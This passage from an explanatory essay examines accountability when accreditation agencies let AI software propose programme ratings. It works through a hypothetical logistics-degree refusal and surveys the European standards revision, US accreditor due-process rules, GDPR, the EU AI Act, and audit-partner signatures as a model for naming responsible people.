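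Suppose an agency in another country has the same rules and lets AI propose ratings. A college applies to open a degree in logistics. The software finds two full-time teachers and proposes "non-compliant" on staffing. The college employs a third teacher on two half-time contracts, but one contract is in a scanned annex that the software could not read. The panel accepts the proposal and writes that "staffing is insufficient". When the draft report arrives, the college replies that it has enough staff and sends its staff list again. The panel changes nothing, and the decision body refuses the programme.

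The appeal raises a question of fact and a question of judgement. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that the second contract exists. Whether two half-time contracts amount to one full-time teacher depends on the purpose of the criterion. If the purpose is to ensure that someone is available to students all week, two contracts in the same department probably satisfy the criterion, but two contracts on campuses 200 kilometres apart may not.

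| Who answers | What it must be able to show | A record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Which contracts it opened, how it counted them, and why it rejected the college's correction | A reviewer's dated note with the count and the reason |
| Decision body | That it considered the college's reply and applied the criterion as it had in earlier cases | Minutes that mention the reply and a comparable case |
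| Agency | Which system it used, what files the system could not read, how often its staffing ratings were wrong in tests, and who approved its use | A test report, a list of unread files and a named officer |

If the panel had opened both contracts and decided that they didn't count, the appeal would be an ordinary dispute about the criterion, and the college would know why if it lost. If nobody opened them, it seems fairer to send the case back, with a short deadline so that the college doesn't lose a year's enrolment over the agency's mistake. The appeal committee could save months by counting the contracts itself and confirming the refusal, but then the college would never have had a chance to answer the real objection, perhaps by offering the teacher one full-time contract. The agency should also check its other recent staffing ratings, since the software has presumably skipped scanned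 annexes elsewhere.

Suppose an agency uses AI to propose a rating although its own rules forbid this. Under the guidelines to the 2015 European standards, the college may appeal on the ground that the agency did not apply its process consistently. The March 2026 draft left this ground out, but *Revision of ESG and EA* (Ghitulica, 2026), presented that April, included a plan to restore it. Without it, the college would have to prove on appeal that the finding itself was wrong. It could still complain about the panel's conduct, but under the draft an institution questions the outcome through an appeal, not a complaint.

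### European standards

Ministers adopt the European standards, which are not law in themselves, but agencies must comply with them to join ENQA or to appear in EQAR, the European register of agencies. The 2015 version still applies and contains no rule on AI. It requires that groups of outside experts, including a student, carry out reviews, that agencies apply published criteria consistently, and that institutions can complain and appeal.

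According to ENQA's *ESG*, BFUG approved the final draft of the new version on 5 November 2026, and ministers are due to adopt it on 26–27 May 2027.

The draft revision of the Standards and Guidelines would make it harder to leave a finding to software. Agencies must follow the standards, while the guidelines describe good practice. EQAR's *Public consultations for the revision of the Standards and Guidelines* (2025) compares the 2015 text with the first draft, which moves several points from the guidelines into the standards, including that reviewers must be competent and independent and that the report is their own. The draft also makes it part of the standard that outcomes rest on evidence from the review. An agency that let AI write a report without reviewers could arguably claim today that it had only departed from good practice, but under the draft it would be breaking a standard.

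The drafters added AI later, after requests in some of the 322 responses to the public consultation. The March draft required "responsible, human-centred" use of AI under human oversight, but only in teaching and assessment. Ghitulica's April plan included an equivalent sentence for external reviews. That sentence would give colleges something firmer to cite than ENQA's AI guidelines, which are voluntary. Colleges would still have to argue about what the sentence means, because the March draft does not define oversight and an agency could claim that a signature is enough.

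Any effect will take time. ENQA lets agencies due to sign a contract for their own review in 2027 postpone it so they can adapt. Agencies need a review only once every five years, so an agency that passes shortly before the change might not face the new standards until about 2032.

### American rules

In the United States, accreditors that want federal recognition must satisfy due-process rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (34 CFR 602.25). The agency has to:

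- publish clear written standards,
- specify any deficiencies in writing,
- consider the institution's written response before it takes adverse action,
- state the basis for that action in writing, and
- offer a hearing before the action becomes final.

The appeals panel cannot include current members of the body that made the decision, and it must have the power to affirm the decision, amend it or send it back. Institutions may bring a lawyer.

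These rules apply to decisions about institutions and programmes, whether a person or an AI produced the finding. "Staffing is insufficient" would probably be too vague to count as a specified deficiency. But the right to a hearing covers only adverse actions such as denial or withdrawal, so a college accredited with a burdensome condition may have no right to one.

A separate provision, 34 CFR 602.15, comes closest to requiring human judgement. It requires agencies to have "competent and knowledgeable individuals" to conduct site evaluations and make accrediting decisions. The rule predates current AI systems and does not mention them. Still, an agency that let proposed ratings stand unless somebody objected would have trouble explaining which individuals had made the decision.

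Courts usually defer to accreditors. In *Professional Massage Training Center v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools and Colleges* (2015), a federal appeals court overturned an order to restore a school's accreditation, partly because judges should not substitute their own view for that of experts in education. If a rating were automated and no expert had formed a view, a school's lawyers could argue that there was nothing to defer to. That argument is untested, but an agency's lawyers would do well to consider it before the agency automates a rating.

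### Data protection and the EU AI Act

Two European laws often cited in discussions of human oversight mostly do not apply to these decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Only natural persons have this right, so even a fully automated refusal of a programme would not in itself breach Article 22, because the university is a legal person.

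Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if an agency used software to approve individual lecturers. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would still cover the software's assessment of a lecturer if an official always followed it. The GDPR's other rules apply in any case to the personal data in staff files and interview recordings.

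Annex III of the EU AI Act classes AI systems in education as high-risk if they decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. These uses all concern how learners are treated. Rating a college is not among them, so Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not cover a system that does this. A borderline case would be an agency that used AI to re-mark a sample of theses to check a programme's level. Read literally, that is an evaluation of learning outcomes, although no student's grade would depend on it.

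An agency could voluntarily follow Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override its output or stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These conditions address Elish's problem, because a chair without time or access to the evidence would not meet them.

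National administrative law may matter more in countries where an accreditation decision is an official act. Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The section governs federal authorities, so it does not settle what German accreditation bodies may do, but it isn't limited to decisions about individuals. Its test is also sensible, since it could allow software to count full-time contracts but not to judge a curriculum.

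### The named partner in financial audit

In audits of company accounts, a named person already answers for the judgement. Under the international standard ISA 220 (Revised), every audit has an engagement partner with overall responsibility for its quality. The partner must be involved enough throughout to have a basis for deciding whether the team's significant judgements are appropriate. ISA 700 (Revised) requires reports on listed companies to name the partner unless this would put the partner's safety at risk. The firm is also responsible, so the client can question both a person and an organisation.

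The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international auditing standards, held eight roundtables on AI with 243 participants in the second half of 2025. According to its *Outcomes and Next Steps Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), participants expected AI agents eventually to coordinate audits from end to end, but still regarded human oversight as "non-negotiable". They also wanted clear accountability for how firms develop, approve and use each tool. The board decided to publish non-binding guidance, which it can update more quickly than a standard. An audit partner's duties therefore stay the same while software takes over more of the work, and partners could also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Their duty to be involved throughout the audit offers some protection, because a partner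 who only signs at the end has breached it.

Evidence is mixed on whether naming the person responsible for an audit improves its quality. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the United Kingdom after partners had to sign in their own names. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham et al., 2019) found little sign of improvement after the United States began to disclose partners' names. This may be partly because the American rule puts the name in a separate form instead of requiring a signature on the report.

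Accreditation agencies can't copy the arrangement outright. An audit partner is a licensed, well-paid professional whom a regulator can fine or ban. A reviewer may serve once a year for a small fee, and might refuse to serve if signing the decision exposed her to a lawsuit. She also has no say over which software the agency buys. It would be fairer to split the role. The panel chair would sign for findings that need judgement, but only if she had the time and access to form one. A named officer of the agency would sign for the software and for any rating that stands without review. In the logistics case, the chair would have to explain why two half-time contracts don't count as one full-time teacher, and the officer would have to explain why nobody had noticed that the software couldn't read the annex.
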